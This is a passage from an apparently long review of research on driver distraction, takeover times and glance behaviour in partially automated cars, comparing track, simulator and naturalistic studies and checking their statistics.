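The Tesla track test gave a different ranking. In *Effects of Distraction in On-Road Level 2 Automated Driving*, Yang, Kuo and Lenné had 36 drivers adjust the temperature, sort emails or choose music. When an unexpected warning sounded, the drivers had to change lanes quickly, as if to avoid an obstacle just ahead. A driver-monitoring system and other sensors recorded their behaviour.

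Looking away from the road before the warning delayed drivers more than having their hands off the wheel. The highly distracting tasks also led to some extremely long glances away from the road, a few lasting more than 30 seconds. A driver warned after looking away that long has to react without recent information about the road.

The Tesla and Austrian drivers had to do quite different things. Drivers need to know where the car is and what is beside it to change lanes safely, but not to touch the wheel. This difference could reverse the ranking, as an example with two hypothetical drivers shows.

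| Driver | Touches the wheel | Starts to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road, one hand in a bag | 1.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Reading a fixed screen, both hands free | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |

A driver reaching into a bag takes longer to touch the wheel than one who is reading, but already knows that the next lane is empty and so steers almost immediately after touching it. The driver who was reading needs another second to look around before steering.

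Real drivers showed part of this pattern in an earlier experiment in Wandtner's thesis. Texting significantly delayed when they switched off the automation and when they began to steer, but not when their hands reached the wheel. Wandtner's explanation, based on earlier research, is that grabbing the wheel after a warning is mostly a reflex. A study that times only how long drivers take to touch the wheel can therefore miss much of the delay caused by looking away.

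The required response probably explains much of the disagreement, but "hands off the wheel" also meant different things in the two tests. The Austrian drivers were reaching into a bag or holding a phone. Adjusting the temperature or choosing music usually leaves nothing to put down, so a Tesla driver's hands may have been free to return to the wheel immediately. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have drivers holding objects and drivers doing visual tasks make the same lane change, and time both the first touch of the wheel and the first steering movement.

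### Two tasks with the same label can cause different delays

In the Austrian test, the visual task caused the shortest delay, but Shi and Bengler found that a visual task can cause a longer delay than one that keeps the hands busy. They tested 36 drivers in a real car on a German track. A second driver, hidden behind a tinted window in the back, steered the car through a traffic jam at up to 60 km/h so that it seemed to drive itself. For about 15 minutes at a time, participants watched a nature documentary, read a text and typed a summary of it, or played Tetris. When the jam cleared, the car signaled them to take over, and timing stopped when they pressed a button on the steering wheel to switch off the automation.

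Drivers took longer to respond to a takeover request after the film or the text than after Tetris. Shi and Bengler chose the tasks to test this because they expected Level 3 drivers to switch to driving more easily from a task that resembles it. Tetris, like driving, involves watching moving shapes, judging positions and responding at the right moment, while a film only requires watching and listening.

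Their explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Participants watched the film and typed the summary on a laptop but played Tetris on a tablet, which may have been easier to put aside. Watching a nature documentary for a quarter of an hour could also leave a driver less alert than playing a game for the same time.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that might have helped to rank everyday tasks. In this "vehicle-in-the-loop" set-up, 41 people aged 20 to 35 sat in the cockpit of a real BYD car, surrounded by a projected motorway. They watched the road, watched a video on a tablet, played a number game on a phone or read a printed book. The car travelled at 100 km/h towards roadworks, and the driver had to brake and move right. Each person did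 this 32 times, with four to ten seconds of warning, for a total of 1,312 takeovers.

Sun and colleagues wanted to predict collisions with a computer model and don't report takeover times by task, but their data show that a driver can react quickly and still crash. About 350 of the takeovers, more than a quarter, ended in a collision. In one of these, the driver had eight seconds of warning and braked after about one second. Just over nine seconds later, the driver hit a car while changing lanes.

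### Tasks that need only listening and speaking

Spoken tasks leave the eyes and hands free, so a track test that timed the first touch might show no delay. In *Effects of in-vehicle auditory interactions on takeover performance*, Hwang, Choi and Kim tested these tasks under Level 2 conditions, in which the driver had to notice the danger unaided. Fifty people aged 20 to 67 sat in a simulator that drove itself at 50 km/h, 27 metres behind another car and past pedestrians on both pavements. At a random moment between one and two minutes into each run, the car ahead braked suddenly or a pedestrian stepped into the road, leaving the driver about two seconds to prevent a collision.

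There was no takeover request. Timing started with the event and stopped when the driver first braked or steered.

| Task | Mean reaction time | Drivers who avoided a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 s | 43 of 50 |
| Repeating each number just heard | 0.88 s | 41 of 50 |
| Listening to an audiobook | 0.91 s | 38 of 50 |
| Recalling the number before the last one | 0.96 s | 34 of 50 |
| Answering text messages by voice | 1.02 s | 34 of 50 |
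| Recalling the number two before the last one | 0.98 s | 36 of 50 |

The last three tasks significantly delayed the reaction. Hwang and colleagues estimate the delay at about a tenth of a second, during which the car travels one to two metres. These delays are small compared with those from typing or searching on the track. But drivers had only two seconds to respond, and significantly fewer of them avoided a collision when they were answering messages or doing the middle memory task.

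The hardest memory task did not significantly increase the number of collisions, although it slowed reactions just as much. In interviews afterwards, 13 of 17 drivers said they had deliberately neglected it to concentrate on the road. This fits their accuracy, as they made more mistakes on this task while driving than when they practised it alone, which was not the case for the middle task. A demanding conversation may therefore be less dangerous than its difficulty suggests, if the driver notices the difficulty and gives the conversation less attention.

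By contrast, repeating sentences by voice did not significantly slow the reaction to the takeover request in the tablet experiment, which Wandtner, Schömig and Schmidt also published as *Effects of Non-Driving Related Task Modalities on Takeover Performance*. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to the level of automation, because a Level 3 driver can give the spoken task full attention until the request comes, while a Level 2 driver must also watch the road.

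The warning may also matter. In Wandtner's simulator, a sound alerted drivers that something was wrong, while Hwang's drivers had to spot it themselves. The smaller experiment, with 30 drivers, may also have missed a small effect, such as a delay of a tenth of a second. Since neither experiment tested both levels, the evidence can't separate these explanations.

### Why other studies report two to three seconds

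A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues collected 520 takeover cases from the literature. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that the mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The track results, at roughly 0.7 to 1.6 seconds, are near the bottom of this range.

Two meta-analyses, one by Zhang and a later one by Weaver and DeLucia, agree with the track tests on the effect of tasks. According to Shi and Bengler's summary, both found that drivers took longer to take over when a task was handheld or visually demanding. The total takeover times are harder to reconcile.

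Much of the difference comes from when timing stops. The international standard defines takeover time as the interval from the request to "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in two ways. Some stop timing at the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate control input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues chose the second interpretation and excluded studies that used other definitions. By their definition, the Austrian and German tests measured only part of a takeover, and the drivers' takeover times would have been longer if there had been anything to steer around.

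The longest figure in the Austrian paper comes from a simulator study by Gold and colleagues (2013), which Morales-Alvarez and colleagues cite as showing that drivers needed about seven seconds to take over. Seven seconds was the time budget, the time between the request and the point where the automation could no longer cope. Drivers who had seven seconds took 2.89 seconds on average, as Liang and colleagues report. Treating the time budget as a reaction time makes the gap between simulators and real cars look far larger than it is.

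Reaction times tend to be shorter in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had recorded. They take the contrast with Zhang's average as a sign that real cars can give substantially different times from simulators. But manufacturers' test drivers are probably trained and waiting to intervene, and the simulator drivers in Hwang's experiment reacted in about 0.9 seconds without any signal. A simulator doesn't make drivers slow by itself, and what they expect and have to do matters at least as much.

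The situation can change takeover time as much as a secondary task does. The table compares pairs of conditions from experiments by Körber and colleagues (2016), Gold and colleagues (2013), Wu and colleagues (2024), Yoon and colleagues (2019) and Li and colleagues (2018), using the figures that Liang and colleagues collected.

| Experiment | What changed | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Körber | Light to heavy traffic, young drivers with no task | 2.58 to 3.52 s |
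| Körber | No task to phone conversation, young drivers in light traffic | 2.58 to 2.76 s |
| Gold | Time budget of 5 to 7 s | 2.10 to 2.89 s |
| Wu | Time budget of 3 to 11 s | 2.07 to 3.47 s |
| Yoon | Visual and vibrating signal to visual signal only, drivers watching a video | 1.88 to 2.42 s |
| Li | Young to old drivers, both reading | 3.61 to 4.33 s |

In Körber's experiment, heavy traffic added almost a second to the reaction time, about five times as much as a phone conversation did. In heavy traffic, drivers have more vehicles to check before they can safely brake or change lanes. The track tests included no other vehicles, so drivers did not have to make these checks.

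Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they are given more time. In Wu's experiment, drivers given 11 seconds took 1.4 seconds longer than those given 3. Drivers with time to spare can look around before acting, so a slower takeover may reflect care rather than lower ability, and a fast one made under a short time budget may be a startled grab at the wheel. In an experiment by Huang and Pitts (2022), however, takeover times barely changed between budgets of four and seven seconds.

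The track tests had no real deadline, which could slow reactions, but participants also had nothing to assess and knew what was coming, which could speed them up. In Austria, the request always came 30 seconds after openpilot started, and each driver repeated the procedure many times in one session. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues accept that some participants may have expected the request, but argue that the conditions remain comparable because this applied to everyone. That is reasonable for comparing tasks, but the results don't show how quickly a driver would react on an ordinary street after an uneventful hour.

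A supervisor in the passenger seat was also ready to take control if the driver did not respond. The supervisor's presence could have slowed drivers' reactions, because someone else would deal with a missed request, or sped them up, because someone was watching. Every run had a supervisor, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

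## What changes between low and moderate urban speeds?

In the Austrian track test, drivers using a phone looked up more often and for longer at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, and they reacted slightly faster. This did not fully make up for the extra speed. When drivers were typing, the car still travelled further during each look at the phone and before they touched the wheel. On real roads, the effect of speed is hard to separate from the effect of traffic, because slow cars are often in traffic jams. Very little glance data comes from city streets.

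### The same drivers at 30 and 50 km/h

When naming colours, drivers looked up 39% more often at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, and each look at the road lasted a quarter of a second longer. When typing backwards, they looked up 21% more often, and each look lasted 0.29 seconds longer. They also reacted faster at 50 km/h, by 0.06 seconds with no task, 0.10 seconds when naming colours and 0.24 seconds when typing.

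Speed made no measurable difference when drivers were searching the bag. They were already watching the road for most of the run, so they could not watch it much more. The test is much more informative about their reaction time than about their glances. For reaction time, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published results runs from 0.04 seconds slower at 50 km/h to 0.09 seconds faster. For the average look into the bag, the interval runs from about four seconds shorter at 50 km/h to nearly two seconds longer, which is too wide to rule out much.

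Morales-Alvarez and colleagues ran 14 tests comparing the two speeds, with these p-values:

| Measure | No task | Visual | Manual | Visual-manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up rate | | 0.016 | 1.00 | 0.041 |
| Mean task glance | | 0.047 | 0.402 | 0.102 |
| Mean road glance | 0.871 | 0.001 | 0.960 | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.414 | 0.008 |

Eight of the 14 are below 0.05. If speed had no effect at all, fewer than one would be expected on average (14 × 0.05 = 0.7). But the researchers did not correct these tests for their number, as they did when comparing tasks. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

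0.05 / 14 ≈ 0.0036

Only the longer looks at the road, in the visual and visual-manual tasks, pass this threshold.

The correction is rather strict here because it limits the chance of even one false positive and doesn't account for the overlap between glance measures (a driver whose looks at the phone get shorter will usually look up more often as well). All eight differences are also in the same direction, with more attention or faster reactions at 50 km/h. Under the milder Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, the faster reaction when typing also remains significant. The other five differences may well be real, but this test can't establish them.

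The largest change, and one of the least certain, was in how long drivers looked at the phone while naming colours. Their average glance fell from 4.4 seconds at 30 km/h to 2.1 seconds at 50 km/h (p = 0.047). The published standard deviations for these glances are 1.17 and 0.42 seconds, but if those were correct, the same test would have given a p-value well below 0.001, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Drivers may have differed far more at 30 km/h than the table shows, as the mismatch in their look-up rates also suggests. In that case, a few people who stared at the phone for a very long time could account for much of the 4.4-second average.

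The runs also differed in more than speed, because participants probably had a few seconds less to become absorbed in the task at 50 km/h. The takeover request always came 30 seconds after they switched openpilot on, but they began the task only once the car had accelerated from rest to the set speed, which takes longer at 50 km/h.

Drivers at 50 km/h also got closer to the end of the 645-metre straight. After 30 seconds at a steady 50 km/h, a car has about 230 metres left, or 16 seconds of driving. At 30 km/h, it has about 395 metres, or 47 seconds. Some drivers may have looked up just to see how much track remained.

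### Faster reactions, longer distances

A car travels 8.3 metres per second at 30 km/h and 13.9 at 50 km/h. A glance at the phone therefore has to be 40% shorter at the higher speed for the car to cover the same distance during it.

When drivers were naming colours, their average look at the phone was 52% shorter at 50 km/h than at the lower speed, and the distance covered during it fell from about 36 to 29 metres. Drivers who were typing shortened their looks by only 25%, so the distance grew from about 39 to 49 metres.

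Drivers looked up more often per second at 50 km/h but less often per metre. Over 100 metres, the number of looks fell from 2.9 to 2.4 while drivers named colours and from 2.3 to 1.7 while they typed. Looks per metre matter for fixed hazards, such as crossings and side streets, because a driver passes the same number of them per kilometre at any speed. Longer looks at 50 km/h helped to compensate, and drivers who were typing watched the road for a total of about 1.5 seconds per 100 metres at both speeds.

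Reaction times would have had to fall by 40% at the moderate speed to keep the reaction distance the same. They fell most when drivers were typing, but only by 15%, so the reaction distance during typing still grew from about 13 to 19 metres.

Braking adds to this. The distance a car needs to stop once the brakes are fully on is:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 14 metres from 50 km/h. The table adds these braking distances to the distance covered during the average reaction time.

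| Task | Reaction distance, 30 km/h | Reaction distance, 50 km/h | Total to stop, 30 km/h | Total to stop, 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 m | 11 m | 12 m | 24 m |
| Visual | 10 m | 16 m | 15 m | 29 m |
| Manual | 12 m | 19 m | 17 m | 33 m |
| Visual-manual | 13 m | 19 m | 18 m | 33 m |

On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the braking part alone would be about 9 and 24 metres.

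Suppose something blocks the road at the shortest distance in which a driver with no task could stop. At 30 km/h, a driver who was typing would hit it at full speed, because the car would cover those 12 metres before the driver reacted. At 50 km/h, this driver would have about 5.5 metres left for braking and would hit the obstacle at about 39 km/h. Typing adds slightly more to the stopping distance at 50 km/h (about 8 metres, compared with 6.5 at 30 km/h), and the collision is also more severe.

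In a real emergency, the car would probably travel farther than these distances. The track times end at the first touch of the controls, but a driver who has to brake also needs time to move a foot to the pedal and press it. The calculation also starts from a warning sound, which a Level 2 car may not give.

### Touchscreen use at different speeds

The Mercedes-Benz data covers much more driving, with 31,378 sequences of touchscreen use, about 11,400 of them under partial automation. Ebel and colleagues divided the sequences into three speed bands. The table shows their estimates for straight roads. They reported the percentage increases, and the other figures are calculated from the coefficients of their statistical models.

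| Speed | Typical look at the screen, manual | Typical look, partial automation | Increase | Chance of a look over 2 s, manual | Chance of a look over 2 s, partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 km/h | 1.4 s | 2.1 s | 47% | 55% | 82% |
| 50–100 km/h | 1.3 s | 1.8 s | 42% | 43% | 76% |
| Over 100 km/h | 1.2 s | 1.6 s | 36% | 39% | 73% |

The last two columns show the chance that a sequence on a typical trip contains at least one such look. Under partial automation at speeds up to 50 km/h, about four in five sequences contained one.

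Under partial automation, drivers' glances at the screen were about 14% shorter at 50–100 km/h than at lower speeds. As on the track, this was not nearly enough to offset the extra distance travelled during each one. A 2.1-second glance at 50 km/h covers 29 metres, while a 1.8-second glance at 100 km/h covers 50 metres.

At higher speeds, drivers seem to have done much the same things in shorter looks, with little sign that they chose simpler tasks. They touched the screen about 4% more often per sequence at 50–100 km/h than at lower speeds, and they made 13% more dragging movements, which are among the more demanding gestures.

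The speed effect is weaker than the table suggests, because it appears only after adjusting for the individual trip and the type of car. Without that adjustment, the median of each sequence's average look at the screen was nearly the same in all three speed bands, at 1.39, 1.38 and 1.42 seconds. Automation, speed and curves together explained 9% of the variation in the length of looks. Adding the trip and car type raised this to 44%, so something about the particular journey or driver mattered much more than speed.

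The slowest band mixes different kinds of driving. A car at 40 km/h could be on a street full of cyclists or in a motorway queue. These cars had a traffic jam assistant that could steer and control speed at up to 60 km/h on multi-lane roads with separate carriageways, although the driver still had to supervise it. Much of the slow driving under partial automation was therefore probably in traffic jams. Ebel and colleagues warn that low speed and a straight road can mean either an easy or a difficult situation.

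The figures above exclude sequences in which the driver never looked at the road, which adds another uncertainty. If most of these were quick taps, the figures overstate how long drivers usually look at the screen. If many were long stares in slow traffic, the figures for the lowest speed band are too low. There is no breakdown by speed to settle this.

In an earlier analysis of the first three months of data, Ebel and colleagues estimated that partial automation lengthened looks on straight roads by 17% at up to 50 km/h, 26% at 50–100 km/h and 17% above that, so the effect did not decline steadily with speed. That analysis included only 714 sequences under partial automation, with as few as 30 to 50 for some combinations of speed and road shape. It also kept sequences without a look at the road. Mercedes-Benz updated the cars' software during the year. The larger analysis is the better guide,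 but the decline from 47% to 36% could partly reflect which trips and software versions were in each speed band.

### Slow and uneven traffic on a motorway

In a Level 3 car on a motorway, drivers looked away from their secondary task for slightly longer when the car moved slowly, which seems to contradict the track result. Liu, Madigan and colleagues (2024), in *Drivers' engagement in NDRTs during automated driving linked to travelling speed*, analysed videos from a prototype that could drive itself and change lanes at up to 110 km/h. NDRTs, or non-driving-related tasks, are the same as secondary tasks.

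The prototype drove on a 95-kilometre stretch of motorway outside a European city in 2020 and 2021. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat with a second steering wheel and pedals. Participants could read or use a phone, and the researchers encouraged them to do so on one of their three drives. The car gave them 60 seconds' notice of the motorway exit and 10 seconds' notice of unexpected events.

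Liu and colleagues kept only the 32 of 79 participants who had spent more than a minute at a time on a task, which left 425 minutes of video. The driver never looked up in 107 of those minutes, a quarter of the total. For each minute, the researchers counted and timed the driver's glances away from the task, most of which were to the road or the dashboard. They had no usable video of the road because of privacy rules, so they used the car's average speed as a stand-in for traffic density and the variation in its speed as a sign of how unsettled the traffic was.

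Average speed had a tiny effect on glances away from the task. They lasted 0.03 seconds longer when the car was travelling 10 km/h more slowly, and their number did not change significantly. The effect may be less certain than it looks, because the published table gives the same test statistic for average speed and speed variation, apart from the sign, which could be a copying error.

Uneven speed mattered far more. Each additional 1 km/h in the standard deviation of speed went with looks that lasted 0.11 seconds longer. Drivers also looked up more often when the speed was less steady, by a larger amount than the paper states. Liu and colleagues describe 10 km/h more variation as leading to 0.34 more looks per minute. But the note under their table says that the model has a log link, which means that it predicts the logarithm of the number of looks. The coefficient of 0.034 for each 1 km/h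 therefore has to be converted:

e^(10 × 0.034) = e^0.34 ≈ 1.40

That is 40% more looks. For example, the model predicts about 2.0 looks per minute for a 40-year-old man with some experience of automation when the car averages 80 km/h with little variation in speed. With 10 km/h more variation, it predicts about 2.8. (The paper's description of its methods mentions a logit link instead, but that is meant for proportions and doesn't suit a count.)

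Even 2.8 looks per minute is only 0.05 Hz, several times lower than the rate in the phone tasks on the track. But these drivers did not have to supervise the car, and they looked up for about three seconds at a time on average, much longer than in the phone tasks.

### Risk, traffic and the movement of the car

The track and motorway results are easier to reconcile if drivers respond to more than speed. The track was empty, so driving at 30 km/h changed only the speed. Slow driving on the motorway usually meant many other vehicles were nearby, and uneven speed meant the car kept braking and accelerating among them.

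Morales-Alvarez and colleagues suggest that drivers on the track felt more at risk at 50 km/h and were therefore more attentive. This is plausible, since there was no traffic to respond to and the car moved steadily at both speeds, but the drivers' trust ratings support it only weakly. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average trust in the automation was 3.4 at 30 km/h and 3.0 at 50 km/h when naming colours, and 2.9 and 2.7 when typing. With no task, it was 4.2 at both speeds. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the sample was too small to detect any but a large difference.

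The faster reactions at 50 km/h also suggest that drivers were more alert, not just more likely to be looking at the road when the sound came. While typing, they looked at the road about 12% of the time at 30 km/h and 21% at 50 km/h. If looking up takes about 0.4 seconds, which is roughly the whole delay in the colour task, that difference of 9 percentage points would shorten the average reaction time by only 0.04 seconds, whereas the measured reduction was 0.24 seconds.

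In the touchscreen data, looks were shorter in the middle speed band than in the lowest, by 14% under partial automation and 10% in manual driving. Studies of manual driving suggest that drivers might also look away for longer at low speed because a slow car needs less steering, but this does not explain the larger difference under automation well, since the car does the steering. Either the drivers were responding to the risk, or the slowest trips under automation were unusually relaxed ones in traffic jams.

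In manual driving, speed has little effect within the range of city speeds. Tivesten and Dozza (2014), in *Driving context and visual-manual phone tasks influence glance behavior in naturalistic driving*, examined 109 occasions when Swedish drivers dialled, read or texted on a phone. The recordings date from 2010, when phones were quite different, but Tivesten and Dozza coded the traffic in more detail than the later studies described here.

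| Speed | Phone tasks | Time looking at the road (median) | Longest look away (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 km/h | 9 | 19.6% | 2.60 s |
| 20–40 km/h | 11 | 24.3% | 2.00 s |
| 40–70 km/h | 18 | 27.5% | 2.05 s |
| 70 km/h or more | 71 | 28.1% | 1.90 s |

Drivers' longest looks away were shorter at higher speeds (p = 0.002), but most of the change came from the few tasks below 20 km/h. The longest looks hardly differed between 20–40 and 40–70 km/h, the ranges closest to the two track speeds. In the 30 seconds before the phone tasks, when drivers were mostly just driving, speed had no measurable effect on their looks away, similar to the result for the bag search on the track. Speed seems to matter mainly during tasks in which drivers are tempted to look away for a long time.

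Traffic had a clearer effect than speed. On rural roads without a barrier between the lanes, drivers using a phone watched the road for 35% of the time when an oncoming vehicle was about to pass, compared with 21% when none was. Their longest look away also fell from 2.0 to 1.7 seconds when a vehicle was approaching. Turning at a junction or in a curve likewise shortened the longest look away to 1.7 seconds. A vehicle ahead in the same lane made no significant difference during phone tasks, although that vehicle is the most likely to brake in front of the driver.

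Tivesten and Dozza suggest that drivers respond to changing situations, and that following another car at a steady distance can give a false sense of safety. This fits the motorway result, where drivers looked up when the car's speed was unsteady. Liu and colleagues likewise think that drivers looked up to find out why the car had braked or accelerated. They can't show this directly, because without a view of the road they can't tell whether drivers reacted to the car's movement or had noticed the traffic around them.

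If the car's movement is the main cue for drivers to look up, partial automation would tend to remove that cue, because adaptive cruise control is meant to change speed smoothly, without jolts. The car would also give no cue for a hazard it had failed to detect, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars.

Drivers can still respond to the road when the car is steering. In the touchscreen data, the typical look at the screen under partial automation at up to 50 km/h was about 21% shorter on curves than on straight roads, a bigger difference than between the lowest and middle speed bands. But not everyone adapts like this. In *Distracted when Using Driving Automation*, He, Kanaan and Donmez compared looks at a tablet search task during simulated highway driving at about 97 km/h. Of the 16 participants who used partial automation, half were experienced drivers and half were novices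 who had held a licence for less than three years.

He and colleagues examined the 85th percentile of glance length, which only the longest 15% of glances exceed. For experienced drivers using automation, it was about half a second shorter on curves than on straight sections. For novices, it was about five seconds on both, with no clear difference. The simulated car could handle these curves, and nobody had told the participants that curves might be a problem. The experienced drivers were also older, so age may explain part of the difference between the groups.

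### Partial automation on city streets

There is little glance data from Level 2 cars on city streets. Drivers use these systems much more on motorways, and a speed under 50 km/h in a large dataset does not mean the car was in a town. The most relevant recent work is *Investigating Driver Behavior in Complex Traffic Situations While Driving Partially Automated Vehicles* (Köning, Miličić and Bogenberger, 2026). It uses data from 20 drivers in real urban traffic, which experts labelled by complexity, and analyses 16 measures of driver behaviour, including glance patterns, at different complexity levels.

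Sorting city driving by complexity makes more sense than sorting it by speed alone. At 30 km/h, a driver who looks at a phone for four seconds takes a very different risk on an empty residential street at night than when passing a school as the children come out. But the track test examined the effect of speed itself, keeping the surroundings the same and changing only the set speed. It seems to be the only direct comparison of 30 and 50 km/h in a real car that steers itself, and its 14 drivers, on a track in Austria, never met another vehicle.

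## Does partial automation make drivers look away for longer?

Partial automation generally makes drivers look away for longer. In two studies of everyday driving, one in Sweden and one in the United States, drivers looked away from the road ahead about 15% of the time in manual driving and 21–23% of the time with the automation on. The average glance away lengthens only slightly in some studies, but long glances tend to become more common. Many new users start cautiously and do more secondary tasks after a couple of weeks. Most of the data come from motorways and other fast roads, and the effect may be smaller on ordinary streets.

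### Tesla owners on streets and highways

For *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024) selected 771 half-minute segments from camera recordings of 12 Tesla owners driving their own cars as usual around Washington, DC. The segments were on surface streets, at about 32 to 89 km/h. The car steered and controlled its speed in 439 of them, and the driver did both in the other 332.

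The researchers defined looks away from the road in two ways. The strict definition includes any look away from the view ahead. The lenient one excludes looks at mirrors, side windows and the instruments, so it mainly covers looks at phones, the centre screen, passengers and objects in the car.

| Per 30-second segment | Strict, manual | Strict, automated | Lenient, manual | Lenient, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
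| Total time looking away | 4.58 s | 6.88 s | 2.05 s | 3.94 s |
| Number of looks away | 5.94 | 7.00 | 2.35 | 3.35 |
| Mean look away | 0.70 s | 0.90 s | 0.56 s | 0.88 s |
| Longest look away | 1.12 s | 1.79 s | 0.73 s | 1.39 s |

All eight differences are statistically significant, but the lenient means for look duration are misleading. Dividing the total time by the number of looks gives 0.87 seconds for manual driving and 1.18 seconds for automated driving. Both are well above the reported means, probably because the researchers counted segments without any look away as zero. By this calculation, automation lengthened the average look by about a third, rather than the 57% implied by the reported means.

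Some of the difference also came from segments in which the car had stopped or nearly stopped. When Anderson and colleagues left these out, the gap shrank by about a third, with the longest look (strict definition) averaging 1.56 seconds with automation and 1.11 without.

Drivers did secondary tasks at nearly the same rate with the automation on as in manual driving. The coders saw 185 tasks in the 439 automated segments and 132 in the 332 manual ones. So the extra time looking away seems to come more from how drivers did the tasks than from how often they did them.

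Tesla drivers on highways also looked away for longer with Autopilot on. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off by choice in non-emergencies. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away less often for driving purposes. Their most frequent and longest looks away were down or at the centre stack for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. Their looks at the road hardly changed in length. But the recordings cover only the moments around a planned takeover, when some drivers may already have been paying more attention than usual.

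Anderson and colleagues list Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Noble and colleagues (2021) among the earlier studies that also found that drivers looked away more under partial automation.

### Why a Swedish study found almost no difference

Morando, Victor and Dozza (2020), in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, concluded that automation had a minimal effect on visual time-sharing, in which a driver's eyes go back and forth between the road and something else. They used a computer rule to identify sequences of at least three looks away from the road, with no look at the road in between lasting more than three seconds.

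The data came from ten Volvo V60s that people drove around Gothenburg in 2014 and 2015. The researchers kept only daytime driving above 60 km/h on straight rural roads and highways, with no other vehicle within 50 metres. That left 1,770 sequences from 16 drivers.

In these sequences, the average glance away from the road lasted 0.94 seconds in manual driving and 0.98 seconds with automation. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.07 seconds shorter to 0.15 seconds longer with automation. In both conditions, drivers watched the road for about half the time.

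The rule explains much of the conflict with the Tesla results, because it compares drivers only while they are already alternating. If automation leads drivers to alternate more often but each episode looks the same as before, these averages will not change. Drivers did look away more overall with automation. In *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, an earlier analysis of the same cars, drivers typically looked at the road about 85% of the time in routine driving without automation and 79% with it.

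Drivers therefore looked away 21% of the time, up from 15%. For the Tesla owners on surface streets, the strict totals in the table are 15% and 23%. The two studies agree fairly well on this measure, even though they seem to contradict each other.

A few other features could have hidden an effect in the Swedish sequences:

- Only two drivers contributed sequences in both conditions, so the comparison is mostly between different people.
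- The eye tracker could not tell a mirror check from a look at a phone, and short mirror checks dilute any change in the longer looks.
- The cars combined adaptive cruise control with a lane keeping aid. Aids of that generation usually nudged the car back as it neared a line and did not hold it in the centre, so these drivers probably had more steering left to do than the Tesla drivers.

### How an average can hide the risk

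Even in the Swedish data, long looks changed more than the average did. The lengths of looks away follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. If μ is the centre of that curve and σ is its spread, then:

mean look = exp(μ + σ²/2)

share of looks over 2 seconds = 1 − Φ((ln 2 − μ) / σ)

Here, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Morando and colleagues estimated μ = −0.19 and σ = 0.50 for manual driving, and μ = −0.16 and σ = 0.52 for automated driving. With these values, the mean look lengthens by only 4%, but the share of looks over two seconds rises by more than a quarter, from 3.9% to 5.0%. The increase is uncertain, with a probability of about 81% under the researchers' model. The same pattern is much stronger in the Mercedes-Benz touchscreen data.

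Counting long looks can miss the problem as well. Suppose a driver looks away 100 times on each of two trips. On both trips, 98 of the looks last one second. The other two last 2.5 seconds each on the manual trip and 5 seconds each on the automated one. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Manual trip | Automated trip |
|---|---|---|
| Mean look away | 1.03 s | 1.08 s |
| Looks over 2 seconds | 2% | 2% |
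| Time when a new hazard would go unseen for over 2 seconds | 1 s | 6 s |

The last row is the total time by which the looks exceed two seconds. If a pedestrian steps out at the start of a five-second look, the driver does not see the pedestrian for five seconds. Any hazard that begins in the first three seconds of that look stays unseen for more than two seconds. There are two such looks, so the total is six seconds.

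The dangerous time is six times as long on the automated trip, even though the mean rises by only 5% and the share of long looks doesn't change. If each trip takes 20 minutes, a hazard that occurs at a random moment has a 0.08% chance of falling within that time on the manual trip and a 0.5% chance on the automated one. Both chances are small for a single trip, but people make hundreds of trips a year.

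Real hazards don't occur at random, and drivers tend to look away at quiet moments, which lowers the risk. But they can't choose these moments well if they don't know what is coming.

### What changes over weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent people cars for a month. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) describes the first trial, in which drivers used a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. At the start, they were about as attentive with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month of using it, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Those signs included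 taking both hands off the wheel, so the result doesn't only reflect where drivers looked.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers in the Boston area. Group A is the 2021 sample with revised coding, so the two papers are not independent. They analysed about 139 hours of driving on motorway-type roads at over 40 km/h. The table, which uses figures from the 2024 preprint, *Rinse and repeat*, shows the share of time drivers spent on visual-manual activities, such as using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming and reaching for things.

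| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
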